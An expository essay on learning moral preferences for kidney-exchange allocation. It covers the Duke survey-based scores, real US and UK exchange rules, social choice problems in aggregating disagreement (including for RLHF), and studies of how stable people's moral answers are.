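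If a kidney exchange allows only two-way swaps, the sizes of the gaps between patients' scores don't matter within a single round of matching. The algorithm can go down the ranking and keep each patient whom it can match along with everyone it has already kept. This always produces the largest possible number of transplants and the highest total score, so the exchange would need only a ranking from the public. The economists Alvin Roth, Tayfun Sönmez and Utku Ünver proposed this method, the priority mechanism, in 2005. In *Strategyproof Voluntary Pairwise Exchange with Dichotomous Preferences*, Tsukamoto (2026) proves that any method closely resembles it if the method wastes no opportunities, makes nobody worse off for taking part, and gives nobody a reason to lie about which kidneys she would accept. Tsukamoto notes that simple two-way exchange is still relevant in countries including France,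 Italy, Sweden and India.

So the team did not need to measure people's preferences very precisely, but it did need to get the order right. That can be difficult, since a majority vote on the same survey answers would have reversed two kinds of patient in the middle of the ranking. The result also depends on using the scores only to break ties. If they could outweigh the number of transplants, the difference between 0.236 and 0.999 would matter a great deal.

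### Has any exchange used the method?

Freedman and colleagues claimed that their work shows "no fundamental technical obstacles to building such a system". This seems right of the algorithm, since the second step needs only one more condition and a new set of weights. But they did not want a real exchange to use their weights, and two of them were just as cautious with the press. "We're not advocating that AI replace human decision-making," Schaich Borg said in The Outline's *Should AI decide who gets a kidney?*, and Dickerson said he didn't think any of them wanted to crowdsource organ allocation fully. Dickerson had helped create the matching software for a US pilot program, so the team had contact with the people who run exchanges.

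No transplant organization appears to have adopted either the scores or the method of getting them from surveys. In later research, Freedman's *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) reused the survey data and an earlier version of the simulation to study disagreement between participants. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues still treated kidney allocation as a test case.

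Before the Duke surveys began, the national US exchange, which belongs to the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), had considered learning its weights from data. Woodbury and Stewart's *Revising Kidney Paired Donation Pilot Program Priority Points* describes a new system that the exchange's subcommittee considered in 2015, based partly on work by Dickerson and Tuomas Sandholm. The system would have looked ahead to future matches, allowed for the chance of a match failing, and learned from data which points best achieved the committee's goals, not which patients the public preferred. The subcommittee remained interested but chose to revise the existing table of points. It wanted more time to study the costs and benefits, and it did not yet know how to write a policy that would explain to patients, in a fully transparent way, how the new system would rank them.

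A table is much easier to publish. OPTN (2024) gives every possible transplant 100 points and adds more for particular features of the match. A patient gets 100 extra points if she was under 18 when she registered and 150 if she has ever donated an organ. Patients whose antibodies rule out most donors get up to 2,000. A patient whose donor gave a kidney but who received none because the exchange broke down gets 1,000,000, which in practice puts her first. HRSA's *Policies*, the federal health agency's list of rule changes up to November 2025, includes a September 2025 change to kidney exchange that affected blood-type matching and the re-evaluation of donors but not the points.

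The US algorithm chooses the set of swaps with the most points, so unlike the Duke algorithm, it can give up a transplant to help a high-priority patient. The four pairs in the earlier example show how. Their transplants get the following points, counting only the 100 basic points and the points for blood type.

| Pair | Basic points | For patient's type | For donor's type | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
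| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 250 | 450 |
| 3 | 100 | 25 | 500 | 625 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 500 | 700 |

The three-way swap between pairs 1, 2 and 3 is worth 1,175 points and the direct swap between pairs 1 and 4 is worth 800, so the exchange would choose three transplants. But if antibodies rule out 95 percent of donors for the patient in pair 4, she gets another 500 points. The direct swap is then worth 1,300, and the exchange would choose two transplants instead of three. Such a rule exists because she may not get another chance for a very long time, while the patients in pairs 2 and 3 may be easier to match later.

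Some of the points are not about patients, such as the 75 extra points a match gets if the same hospital registered both the patient and the donor. According to Woodbury and Stewart, hospitals were keeping their easy-to-match pairs for internal swaps, which left mostly hard-to-match pairs in the national pool. In a survey of transplant professionals, 57 percent said that hospitals had too little incentive to enter pairs they could match themselves. The committee could not have learned how to solve this problem from a survey about which patients deserve a kidney.

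The British exchange is closer to the Duke design. Its rules, in NHSBT's *Living Donor Kidney Transplantation* (2026), took effect in April 2026. Every three months, an algorithm developed with the University of Glasgow works through five goals in strict order:

1. Choose as many two-way exchanges as possible, also counting any three-way exchange that contains a possible two-way one.
2. Choose as many transplants as possible.
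3. Use as few three-way exchanges as possible.
4. Among the three-way exchanges, include as many as possible that contain a two-way one.
5. Maximize the total score of the matches.

A later goal can only break ties left by the earlier ones, so the score has the same role as in the Duke algorithm. The British rules would also choose the three-way swap in the four-pair example, because pairs 1 and 2 could swap directly if pair 3 dropped out. But they would prefer a two-way swap to a three-way swap without such a fallback, while the Duke algorithm would choose the three-way swap because it counts planned transplants. The British preference can make sense if many matches fail. If each transplant has an independent 50 percent chance of being possible and one failure stops the whole swap, a two-way swap produces 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 transplants on average and a three-way swap produces 3 × 0.125 = 0.375.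 If the other assumptions hold, the two-way swap has the higher average whenever that chance is below two-thirds.

The British score depends mostly on waiting time. A patient gets 50 points for each earlier round of matching she has taken part in, up to 50 for antibodies, up to 15 for a close tissue match, and 3 if the two donors' ages are less than 20 years apart. Two extra rounds of waiting therefore outweigh everything else combined. Private exchanges can have different priorities. In the United States, the National Kidney Registry's *Kidney Matching Tips* tells hospitals that patients with vouchers come before patients in ordinary pairs. Patients typically get a voucher because someone donated a kidney on their behalf in advance.

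Neither national exchange gives or takes away points for a patient's drinking, criminal record or dependents. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg report that many people in the team's surveys wanted transplant centers to consider a patient's dependents, violent crimes and responsibility for her own illness. The official rules therefore differ from what much of the public says it wants, though they are closer on age. The US exchange gives children points, and the British rules bar a kidney from an altruistic donor from going to anyone 30 or more years older than the donor. Under the British rules, a 70-year-old cannot get a kidney from an altruistic 35-year-old even if nobody else in the exchange could use it, whereas the Duke algorithm would have turned her down only in a tie.

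## Whose judgments should count when people disagree?

The scores in the kidney algorithm came from 289 people who often disagreed. When neither patient had cancer, 180 of them preferred a young heavy drinker to an old light drinker, and the other 109 preferred the old light drinker. Whenever the algorithm had to break a tie directly between two such patients, it chose the young one, so it never followed the preference of the 109.

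In the framework paper, Conitzer and colleagues listed three ways to handle disagreement. An AI system could adopt the values of a particular person or group, which they described as a type of moral relativism. It could model many people's values and choose what to do by a vote among the models. Or it could use only the values all of these people share.

These can give different answers, or none. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and three patients: a parent of small children, the youngest patient, and the patient who has waited longest. Three people rank the patients.

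| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | Parent | Youngest | Longest wait |
| Ben | Youngest | Longest wait | Parent |
| Chloe | Longest wait | Parent | Youngest |

If the hospital adopts one person's values, the answer depends entirely on which person it picks. If it uses only the values they share, it gets no answer, because the three people do not all agree about any pair of patients. Majority voting does not settle the choice either, because the majority preferences form a cycle. Ana and Chloe prefer the parent to the youngest patient, Ana and Ben prefer the youngest to the one who has waited longest, and Ben and Chloe prefer the one who has waited longest to the parent. Whichever patient the hospital chooses, two of the three people would prefer the same other patient. If the hospital holds votes on two patients at a time, the patient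 left out of the first vote always wins.

If Chloe swaps her second and third choices, the youngest patient beats each of the others by two votes to one. The choice based on Ana's values would still be the parent, and shared values would still not determine a choice.

Unanimity is not much use in larger groups either. In the kidney survey, fourteen people chose the 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer over the 30-year-old with neither problem, so values shared by everyone would not have settled even that case. Broad agreement can still rule out some factors. The team left out race, for example, because most participants rejected using it.

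Different voting rules can resolve a cycle in different ways. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters.

| Voters | Ranking |
| --- | --- |
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Majorities prefer A to B (12 to 11), B to C (13 to 10) and C to A (15 to 8). The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place, so C wins with 25 points. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B. A method called ranked pairs discards the narrowest majority, A over B, so B wins.

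The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for three or more options avoids every problem of this kind. He required a rule to produce a consistent ranking whatever the voters' preferences, to respect unanimous preferences, and to rank A against B using only the voters' preferences between those two. Only a dictatorship, in which one person's ranking always prevails, meets all three requirements. Most voting theorists give up the third. The designer of a moral AI therefore has to choose a rule, and the choice can determine who gets the kidney.

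### What one score hides

The kidney study aggregated participants' preferences by fitting one set of Bradley-Terry scores to everyone's choices, although Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) say in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, a parallel study of self-driving cars, that it involved no explicit aggregation of preferences and no voting. Because every participant judged every pair, the scores rank patients by the number of comparisons they won. This amounts to a Borda count, so the ranking can contradict a majority vote between two patients.

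The scores also don't distinguish a divided group from an undecided one. If half of the participants always choose A and the other half always choose B, the two options get equal scores, just as they would if everyone tossed a coin.

Freedman tried to preserve the disagreement in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, using the Duke survey data and a model that economists developed to estimate demand for products. In this model, a patient's value to a given person is

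β₁ × (is 30) + β₂ × (drinks rarely) + β₃ × (has no cancer) + ε.

Each item in parentheses is 1 if true and 0 if false, the βs are that person's weights, and ε is a random error. The weights follow a normal distribution across the population, with an average for each weight and a measure of how the weights vary together. The model can therefore represent a population in which, say, the people who care most about age care least about drinking.

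Each time a patient-donor pair joined the simulated exchange, Freedman's algorithm drew a new set of weights from this distribution and used them to score every patient who could receive that donor's kidney. The weights did not represent the donor's own views. As in the original algorithm, the scores only broke ties.

Freedman compared this algorithm with the original Duke algorithm and one that ignored preferences, running each 50 times over five simulated years. The main measure was the average rank of the patients who got kidneys, from 1 (the kind of patient that the randomly drawn weights favored most) to 8. The median result was 4.06 without preferences, 3.66 with the original algorithm's single set of scores and 3.24 with varying weights. By this measure, allowing for disagreement helped about as much as using preferences at all. Each algorithm matched about 62 percent of patients.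 With the single set of scores, the top-ranked kind of patient almost always got a kidney, while varying the weights spread the kidneys more evenly.

However, the measure favors the new algorithm, because it scores each transplant with the same randomly drawn weights that the algorithm was designed to satisfy. The more convincing result is that unpopular kinds of patient got more kidneys with no drop in the total. The drawback is that a random draw may lead to different outcomes for two similar patients, which some people would call fair, like a lottery, and others arbitrary.

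### Weighing harms and steering cars

In papers from 2015 to 2019, Conitzer and several co-workers studied how a group could agree on how bad different harms are relative to each other. Conitzer's slides in *Social Choice for Moral AI* begin with the question of how many gallons of gasoline a person would have to use for it to be as bad as producing one bag of landfill trash. If three people answer 2, 4 and 10, the group can take the median, 4. The person who answered 2 could not lower the median by answering 0, so she has no reason to exaggerate.

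A third harm, clearing forest, causes trouble.

| Voter | Gallons of gasoline per bag of trash | Square meters of forest per gallon | Square meters of forest per bag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 100 | 200 |
| 2 | 1 | 300 | 300 |
| 3 | 3 | 200 | 600 |
| Median | 2 | 200 | 300 |

Each voter's answers are consistent because the first two numbers multiply to give the third, but the medians are inconsistent because 2 × 200 is 400. One solution is to choose the consistent numbers with the smallest total difference from everybody's answers, which are 1.5, 200 and 300. But if the voters measure forest in hectares, the differences in area become tiny and the same rule gives 2 gallons per bag instead of 1.5, even though a moral judgment about trash should not depend on the unit for forests.

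Conitzer and his co-workers solved this by comparing the logarithms of the numbers, and proved that, under mild conditions, no other rule in the same family is independent of units. But the rule does not always give a single answer. In this example, the answer in the slides (2, 200 and 400) ties with 1.5, 200 and 300.

The result can also depend on whether people vote on whole options or on their features. Suppose three people judge how bad gasoline is by adding a score for its effect on global warming to a score for its effect on energy dependence. Their scores are 2 and 1, 1 and 2, and 1 and 1, so their totals are 3, 3 and 2, with a median of 3. The median score for each feature is 1, and those medians add up to only 2.

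Noothigattu and colleagues combined people's weights on features. They used 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 visitors to the Moral Machine website. Their system works in four steps:

1. Collect each person's choices between pairs of outcomes.
2. Learn how much weight each person gives to each of 23 features, such as the number of children or whether pedestrians are crossing illegally.
3. Average everyone's weights into one summary model, because a car about to crash has no time to consult a million separate ones.
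4. When a dilemma arises, use the summary model to work out how the voters would rank the available outcomes, and apply a voting rule.

Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the choice of voting rule hardly matters in the last step. The outcome with the highest average score wins under any rule that treats all voters alike and all outcomes alike, and never penalizes an outcome for gaining support. These rules agree only because the third step has already averaged the voters' separate views into one set of weights, so the important decision was to take that average.

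To check what the averaging lost, Noothigattu and colleagues compared the summary model's choices with a Borda count based on the individual models. The two agreed 98.2 percent of the time with two outcomes and 95.1 percent with ten. This agreement does not show that the individual models were accurate, and each person made only about 14 choices on average, far too few to estimate 23 weights precisely. In a separate test with simulated voters and ten features, 30 choices per voter were enough to find the right winner 84.3 percent of the time. Averaging over a million people may cancel much of the error, but the researchers could not test this because they did not know what the real voters would have chosen together.

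### From patients to chatbots

By 2024, Conitzer and Freedman were applying these ideas to language models. Their paper with Stuart Russell and nine others grew out of a workshop in Berkeley in December 2023. It concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's responses, a second program learns from those comparisons to score responses, and further training makes the model more likely to give high-scoring ones. As in the kidney survey, a single set of scores has to represent everyone's judgments.

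Conitzer and colleagues propose choosing explicitly how to combine people's judgments. A jury could rank the responses to each question, and a voting rule could combine the rankings before the scoring program learns from them. Alternatively, a program could learn to predict how different kinds of people would rate a response, and then simulate a representative group. In the most radical version, the simulated people vote on candidate responses every time somebody uses the chatbot. This extends the framework paper's idea of letting models of people vote from kidney allocation to chatbot responses.

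They also explain why the choice of rule matters. Suppose 52 percent of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant and 48 percent an Indian one. If somebody lists the two floors of the Chinese restaurant separately and its supporters split evenly, the Indian restaurant wins with 48 percent against 26 and 26. Chatbots often produce near-identical responses, so a good rule should not let duplicates change the result. Duplicates can change the result under the Borda count, which some standard training methods use implicitly. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) later gave specific cases in which near-duplicates distort the standard methods.

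*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a method that learns a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single score, much as Freedman did for patients. The method can also detect when hidden differences between the people giving feedback affect their choices.

Conitzer and colleagues consider building several AI systems for groups with different values, much as diners who disagree can go to different restaurants. But they warn that this could divide people unnecessarily and that the systems might come into conflict. Separate systems would not help with kidney allocation, since a single exchange has to serve everybody in the pool.

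### What does a majority owe a minority?

Averaging can give a minority less than its share, even though it looks like a compromise. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) studied how the method used by Noothigattu and colleagues behaves in a simple population of two groups, where everyone within a group agrees.

We can picture each group's weights as an arrow. If the possible cases vary evenly in every direction, groups whose arrows are 90 degrees apart disagree about half of all cases, and groups 150 degrees apart disagree about five-sixths. The minority wins a share of the disputed cases equal to

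(angle between the majority's arrow and the average arrow) ÷ (angle between the two groups' arrows).

A minority of 30 percent gets its way in about 26 percent of disputes when the arrows are 90 degrees apart, but in only about 13 percent when they are 150 degrees apart, so its share falls as the disagreement grows.

The result is worse if people exaggerate. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can report weights that make the average match its own true view. Feffer and colleagues proved that the majority wins every dispute whenever the reports are stable, meaning that neither group could gain by changing its own. No stable reports exist if the groups are close in size and almost opposed.

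This part of the objection assumes that people know the size of each group and where the average lies. The workers who judged imaginary patients for a dollar had neither this knowledge nor much reason to exaggerate. Patients' organizations might have both if a real exchange used their answers. The first part of the objection does not depend on people answering strategically.

Feffer and colleagues considered taking the median of each weight instead. That removes the reason to lie, but in their two-group model the majority then wins every dispute, even when everyone is honest. Another option is to pick one person at random and follow her views. A 30 percent minority would then win 30 percent of disputes on average, and nobody would gain by lying. Economists have long considered this method unattractive because it leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone else. Freedman's algorithm also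 draws views at random for each donor, but uses them only to break ties. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim et al. (2026) propose a newer method for language models that aims to give each group influence in proportion to its size. A designer can adjust how far the method favors proportional influence over choosing an option that beats every other in a majority vote.

A proportional share makes sense when two reasonable groups disagree about how much a patient's age or drinking should matter, but it is not always the right goal. If 10 percent of people want to deny kidneys to members of another race, fairness does not require giving them their way a tenth of the time. Some views have to be ruled out before votes are counted, and a voting rule cannot identify which ones.

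### A fair compromise or the right answer?

The framework paper gives two reasons to combine people's moral judgments. A wide range of people could accept the result, and individual mistakes may cancel out. Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, calls methods based on the first reason compromise solutions and methods based on the second epistemic solutions, which treat people's judgments as evidence of what is right. Robinson classifies the kidney study as a compromise. A 2019 paper by Hanrui Zhang and Conitzer is closer to an epistemic solution, because it assumes that there is one correct concept and that each person has a noisy version of it.

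The two aims can call for opposite decisions. Suppose two people think an act would be slightly better than doing nothing, by 1 unit, while a third thinks it would be terrible, by 100 units. A majority vote would favor the act. An epistemic system might give each person a one-third chance of being right. The act's expected gain would then be about 0.7 units and its expected loss about 33, so the system would reject it.

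They also lead to different answers to a question from Conitzer, Schaich Borg and Sinnott-Armstrong's 2017 paper, which Conitzer quotes in the slides: "Whose preferences should count and what should be the voting rule used?" A fair compromise presumably gives an equal vote to everyone the decision affects. Someone searching for the truth can give more weight to people who are better informed or have proved more reliable, and less to people who merely repeat each other. The 109 participants who favored the old light drinker have some claim to influence only if the aim is compromise, but if the aim is truth, their number is still a reason to be less confident that the majority is right.

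The epistemic approach needs some reason to think that ordinary people's judgments are a reliable guide to the moral truth. Robinson notes that if finding the correct moral theory is like finding the correct theory of physics, a popular vote may produce only a "folk morality". Compromise avoids this problem, but it assumes that a fair procedure is good enough even when it reaches a wrong answer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of the field, leans toward compromise, describing alignment as finding fair principles for including people's different values.

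Robinson suggests choosing the method with the least moral risk, meaning the chance of a moral mistake and how serious it would be. This is sensible advice for a kidney exchange, where using scores only to break ties limits the harm a bad score can do. The advice does not remove the disagreement, because people who rank patients differently may also differ about which mistakes are serious.

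## Are people's moral answers steady enough to learn from?

In the original kidney survey, each of the 289 participants judged each pair of patients once, and the team treated the answer as that person's view. Researchers do the same in nearly all surveys of this kind. They assume that a person would give the same answer next week, unless she had learned something relevant or something had swayed her, such as advice from an AI system.

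Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, explain why instability matters more in morality than in taste. Nobody criticizes a diner for ordering pasta one day and pizza the next, but if someone says on Monday that capital punishment is wrong and on Tuesday that it isn't, we expect her to have a reason. Her two judgments can't both be correct, and if we can't tell which to trust, we should doubt them at least as much as when two equally competent people disagree.

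### Ten sessions in two weeks

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues in the Duke program tested the assumption by repeatedly asking people which of two patients should get a kidney. They recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person made 60 choices a session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Most of the pairs were random, but six appeared in every session, once per session in the first study and twice in the second. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and reordered their features to make the repeats harder to recognize.

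Many participants dropped out, so the results come from the 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second who gave at least 300 answers. The researchers chose three of the six repeated cases to be easy and three to be hard. This is one of the hard cases from the second study:

| Feature | Patient A | Patient B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Years of life gained | 10 | 20 |
| Elderly dependents | 1 | 0 |
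| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 3 |
| Weekly work hours after the transplant | 20 | 40 |
| Weight | Underweight | Obese |

Participants chose patient A 52.9 percent of the time.

The researchers measured response stability as the share of a participant's choices that went to the patient she picked more often. Someone who picks the same patient 8 times out of 10 has a stability of 80 percent. The lowest possible value is 50 percent, because one of the two patients must get at least half of the choices. A person who tossed a coin on all 20 occasions would score about 59 percent on average, so these percentages make people's answers look steadier than they are.

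| Repeated cases | Stability in Study One | Stability in Study Two |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three easy cases | 99.0%, 99.5%, 99.0% | 99.0%, 99.6%, 99.4% |
| Three hard cases | 95.3%, 93.9%, 89.7% | 85.8%, 86.4%, 87.9% |

Two of the hard cases in the first study did not divide people much. Boerstler and colleagues put the instability in controversial cases at around 10 to 18 percent, but their detailed results for the four cases that did divide people range only from 10 to 14 percent. Consistency also varied widely from person to person. Some participants split their answers to a hard case evenly, while 5 of the 52 in the second study never changed an answer to any of the six cases.

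These figures understate how often people would answer differently if surveyed again, because they count only departures from a person's usual choice. If someone picks patient A 86 percent of the time, the chance that two of their answers will differ is 2 × 0.86 × 0.14, or 24 percent. After allowing for variation between participants, the average chance for the three hard cases in the second study is roughly a fifth.

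A change of that size would not have reversed the lopsided results in the original kidney survey, but it could have reversed the close ones. For example, the 30-year-old heavy drinker with cancer was chosen over the 70-year-old with neither problem by only 151 votes to 138. If a fifth of those respondents had answered differently a week later, about 58 people would have switched, and a net shift of seven votes toward the 70-year-old would have reversed the majority.

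### Why did the answers change?

Haste does not seem to explain the instability. Leaving out quick answers did not make the remaining ones clearly more stable. In the hard cases of the second study, participants took longer when they departed from their usual choice. In the case above, they averaged 13.7 seconds for these answers and 9.1 seconds for the others. Mouse slips are also unlikely to explain much, because participants had to confirm each choice in a separate window and went back less than 2 percent of the time.

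The number of differences between the patients did not explain the changes either. In one easy case, the patients differed in all five features, and stability was still 99 percent.

The closeness of the decision did matter. The researchers estimated each participant's feature weights from their choices and used the weights to score every patient. In the hard cases, the further apart a participant's scores for the two patients were, the more stable their answers tended to be (a correlation of 0.43, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Participants did not rate the difficulty themselves, though. The correlation is also probably somewhat inflated, because the repeated cases supplied a fifth of the choices used to estimate the weights in the second study, and wavering on a case would itself tend to pull the two patients' scores together.

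People's answers are least dependable on close decisions, which is awkward for machine learning because a program learns most about a person's weights from those decisions. It learns little from a choice that almost everyone finds obvious.

### Did people use the same rule every day?

Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. The table gives the average agreement between models that used random forests, a method that combines many decision trees.

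| Models compared | Study One | Study Two |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same person, different sessions | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Different people | 75.2% | 73.4% |
| Imaginary person with one fixed rule, different sessions | 88.3% | 88.6% |

The imaginary person never changes her mind, yet the models of her disagree about 11 or 12 percent of pairs, because 60 choices are too few to determine her rule. So only about 7 to 9 percentage points of the disagreement between a real person's sessions suggest that that person changed how they decided.

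The researchers were surprised that people agreed with themselves only about six points more than with others. But to compare different people, they trained each model on all of a person's sessions, while to compare a person with themselves, they trained each model on only one session. More data usually makes a model more reliable, so using equal amounts would probably have shown a larger gap.

In *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*, Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues (2024) tried to improve a model of the whole group by adding a measure of how consistently participants had answered, apparently using the same survey data. The effect on accuracy ranged from a drop of 0.7 percentage points to a gain of 0.2, depending on the algorithm. The models were already right about 90 percent of the time, probably because most random pairs are easier than the hard repeated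 ones. High accuracy on an ordinary test therefore does not show that a program can predict the decisions people find difficult.

### The same dilemmas a week later

Other moral judgments change about as often. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave 288 people six dilemmas in which an agent could sacrifice one person to save five. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the agent should do it, and did so again six to eight days later, with the characters' names changed. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66.

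In one dilemma, 56 percent of participants changed their rating and 20 percent crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. Those who crossed moved by 3.4 points on average, so most made more than a small shift around the midpoint. In another dilemma, 10 percent crossed. These rates are similar to the one-fifth estimated above for hard kidney cases, although participants in the dilemmas could also choose a neutral answer.

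In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, a capstone project at Duke, Rehren (2020) found that good reasons, such as an argument heard during the week, could not easily explain why people had changed their minds. Philosophers would not worry about changes made for such reasons. The strangeness of the dilemmas probably does not explain the changes either, because judgments about them were about as stable as answers to two general questionnaires on morality.

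### Letting people flip a coin

Participants in the kidney stability studies had to pick a patient even if they did not want to. In *Indecision Modeling* (2020), McElfresh, Chan and colleagues tested what happens when people can decline. They showed two groups the same 15 pairs of patients, who differed in age, drinking and number of child dependents. The first group, of 60 people, had to choose a patient from each pair. The second, of 62, could also "flip a coin", and did so for 30 percent of its answers.

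People who want to flip a coin don't seem to choose at random when forced to decide. Researchers often assume they would, on the grounds that they see the two options as equal. If that were right, the more popular patient in each pair should have received about 77 percent of the votes in the group that had to choose, but the actual figure was 83 percent. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71 percent of the answers that would have been coin flips went to the more popular patient. McElfresh and colleagues rejected the assumption with a statistical test, but the test treated each person's 15 answers as independent, so it overstated the certainty.

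Forced choices can hide the fact that many people would rather leave a decision to chance. For one pair of patients, 54 of the 60 people who had to choose picked the same patient, but 35 of the 62 people who were allowed to flip a coin chose to flip it. McElfresh and colleagues saw the same pattern for patients who differed by a single drink a week. People overwhelmingly chose the lighter drinker when they had to choose, but most preferred a coin flip when it was an option. A program trained only on the forced answers would learn that a difference of one drink a week should decide who gets a kidney.

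In a second study, the researchers tried to model why people flip. Each model gives a patient a value, u, based on the three features, and calculates a score for each of the three possible answers. The probability of an answer is

e^(its score) / (sum of e^(score) over all three answers).

In the simplest model, the score for choosing patient A is u(A) − u(B), the score for choosing B is u(B) − u(A), and the score for the coin is a fixed threshold, λ. If λ is 1 and A's value is 0.5 higher than B's, the participant flips the coin 55 percent of the time, chooses A 33 percent of the time and chooses B 12 percent of the time. If the difference rises to 3, she chooses A 88 percent of the time and almost never chooses B.

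The other models change the scores to represent different reasons for indecision. The researchers fitted each model to 20 of a participant's 40 answers and tested it on the other 20. They excluded people who never flipped, leaving 106 participants.

| When the participant tends to flip a coin | People whose other answers it predicted best |
| --- | --- |
| The patients' values are close | 29 |
| The patients' values are far apart | 11 |
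| Both values are low | 8 |
| Both values are high | 22 |
| Neither patient is clearly better on every feature | 0 |

A neural network did best for another 30 people. For the typical participant, though, it did slightly worse than random guessing because it had fitted the first 20 answers too closely. A standard choice model did best for five people, and random guessing did best for one.

The second-most successful theory of indecision makes intuitive sense, since people may not want to turn down either of two very deserving patients. Flipping a coin when one patient seems far more deserving is harder to explain. The differences between the models were small, however. For the median participant, the two best theories gave the actual answers a typical probability of 43 or 44 percent, compared with 41 percent for the standard model and 33 percent for random guessing. With only 20 test answers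 per person, some people were probably matched to the wrong theory, so the evidence that people have different reasons for not deciding is stronger than the evidence about any one person's reason.

### Choosing the next question

Collecting each answer takes time and money, so researchers want to ask as few questions as possible. In active learning, a program uses a person's earlier answers to choose the next question, picking the one whose answer should reveal the most about her views.

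Suppose a program is used to find how many extra years on the waiting list outweigh having a child, and the answer lies between 0 and 16. In the first question, one patient has a child and the other has waited 8 years longer. If the participant favors the parent, the next question raises the difference to 12 years, and so on. Four answers narrow the range to a single year. But if the first answer was a slip, every later question falls in the wrong half of the range. Practical methods reduce the damage by treating earlier answers as somewhat uncertain.

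*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) compared two such methods with asking random questions. One asks about the pair closest to the boundary between the program's two predictions. The other, a Bayesian method, keeps track of many models that could explain the answers so far and asks the question that should best distinguish them. The researchers tested both on simulated people, who answered up to 50 questions and were usually given a fixed weight for each feature.

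In the first test, each simulated person changed her weights once. With five features, the Bayesian method usually recovered quickly. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both methods often did no better than random questions and sometimes did worse, because their earlier questions targeted weights the person no longer used.

Active learning also lost most of its advantage when the program assumed the wrong kind of rule. This happened when people used simple rules of thumb instead of adding up points, when they considered many facts the program did not have, or when a feature's importance depended heavily on other features.

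The Bayesian method still beat random questions when a person had fixed weights but sometimes misjudged which patient scored higher. If her weights varied from one question to the next, active learning rarely helped. The kidney data do not show which description fits real people better, since both predict that people will waver most on close calls.

Keswani and colleagues suggest remedies such as ignoring a person's first few answers or giving recent ones more weight. These remedies require some idea of how the person's views change, which the program usually lacks at the start. The simulations show when the methods could fail, but only a study with real participants can show how often they do.

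### What a single comparison leaves out

Even a perfectly consistent person may care about something that she cannot express by choosing between two patients. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, an outside critique from July 2026, Flanigan and Si point out that some moral aims concern a whole policy. For example, someone may want each region to get its proportional share of kidneys, so whether the next kidney should go north or south depends on where the others go.

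Their simplest example has two recipients and two goods, which could just as well be kidneys. Suppose one kidney arrives on Monday and another on Tuesday, and each could go to a patient in North or an equally needy patient in South. A participant mostly wants each town to get one, but she also slightly favors North, where her family lives. In the table, fairness has 90 percent of the weight and family has 10 percent.

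| Monday's kidney | Tuesday's kidney | Fairness | Family | Weighted total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North | North | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| North | South | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| South | North | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| South | South | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a survey, she must say who should get Monday's kidney. Fairness favors North if Tuesday's kidney will go to South, and vice versa. She has no information about Tuesday, so these considerations cancel out and she answers "North" because of her family. She gives the same answer about Tuesday's kidney for the same reason. A program that learns from her answers will send both kidneys to North, for a total score of 0.10, although she would be much happier with either of the policies that score 0.95.

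Flanigan and Si prove that when an aim cancels out in this way, nobody can work out its weight from single comparisons, however many answers they collect. The proof assumes that the participant considers equally every policy that could be in force for the other kidneys.

If she wants North to get 55 percent of the kidneys and South 45 percent, her aim no longer cancels out completely. But under a natural way of averaging over the possibilities, her aim favors North in both questions, and the program again gives North all the kidneys.

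The Duke simulation had already produced a pattern like this. Drinking mattered much more for patients who were hard to match, and someone comparing two patients has no way to object to that.

A survey can sometimes supply the missing facts, for example by telling participants that the last three kidneys went to South. This works only if the designers know in advance which facts matter. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to describe their aims in words, turning each aim into a formula, and then using comparisons to estimate the weight of each aim. A participant could then say that she cares about regional shares, but someone would still have to translate her words into a formula correctly.

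Flanigan and Si's second criticism is that the Bradley-Terry model doesn't distinguish inner conflict from indifference. Suppose one participant's reasons for choosing patient A have a strength of 0.50 and their reasons for choosing B a strength of 0.45, while another participant's reasons have strengths of 0.05 and 0. The difference is 0.05 both times, so the model predicts the same answers, even though the first participant is torn between two strong claims and the second hardly cares. Flanigan and Si therefore record the total strength of the reasons as well as the difference. They treat a low total as indifference, and a high total with a relatively small difference as conflict.

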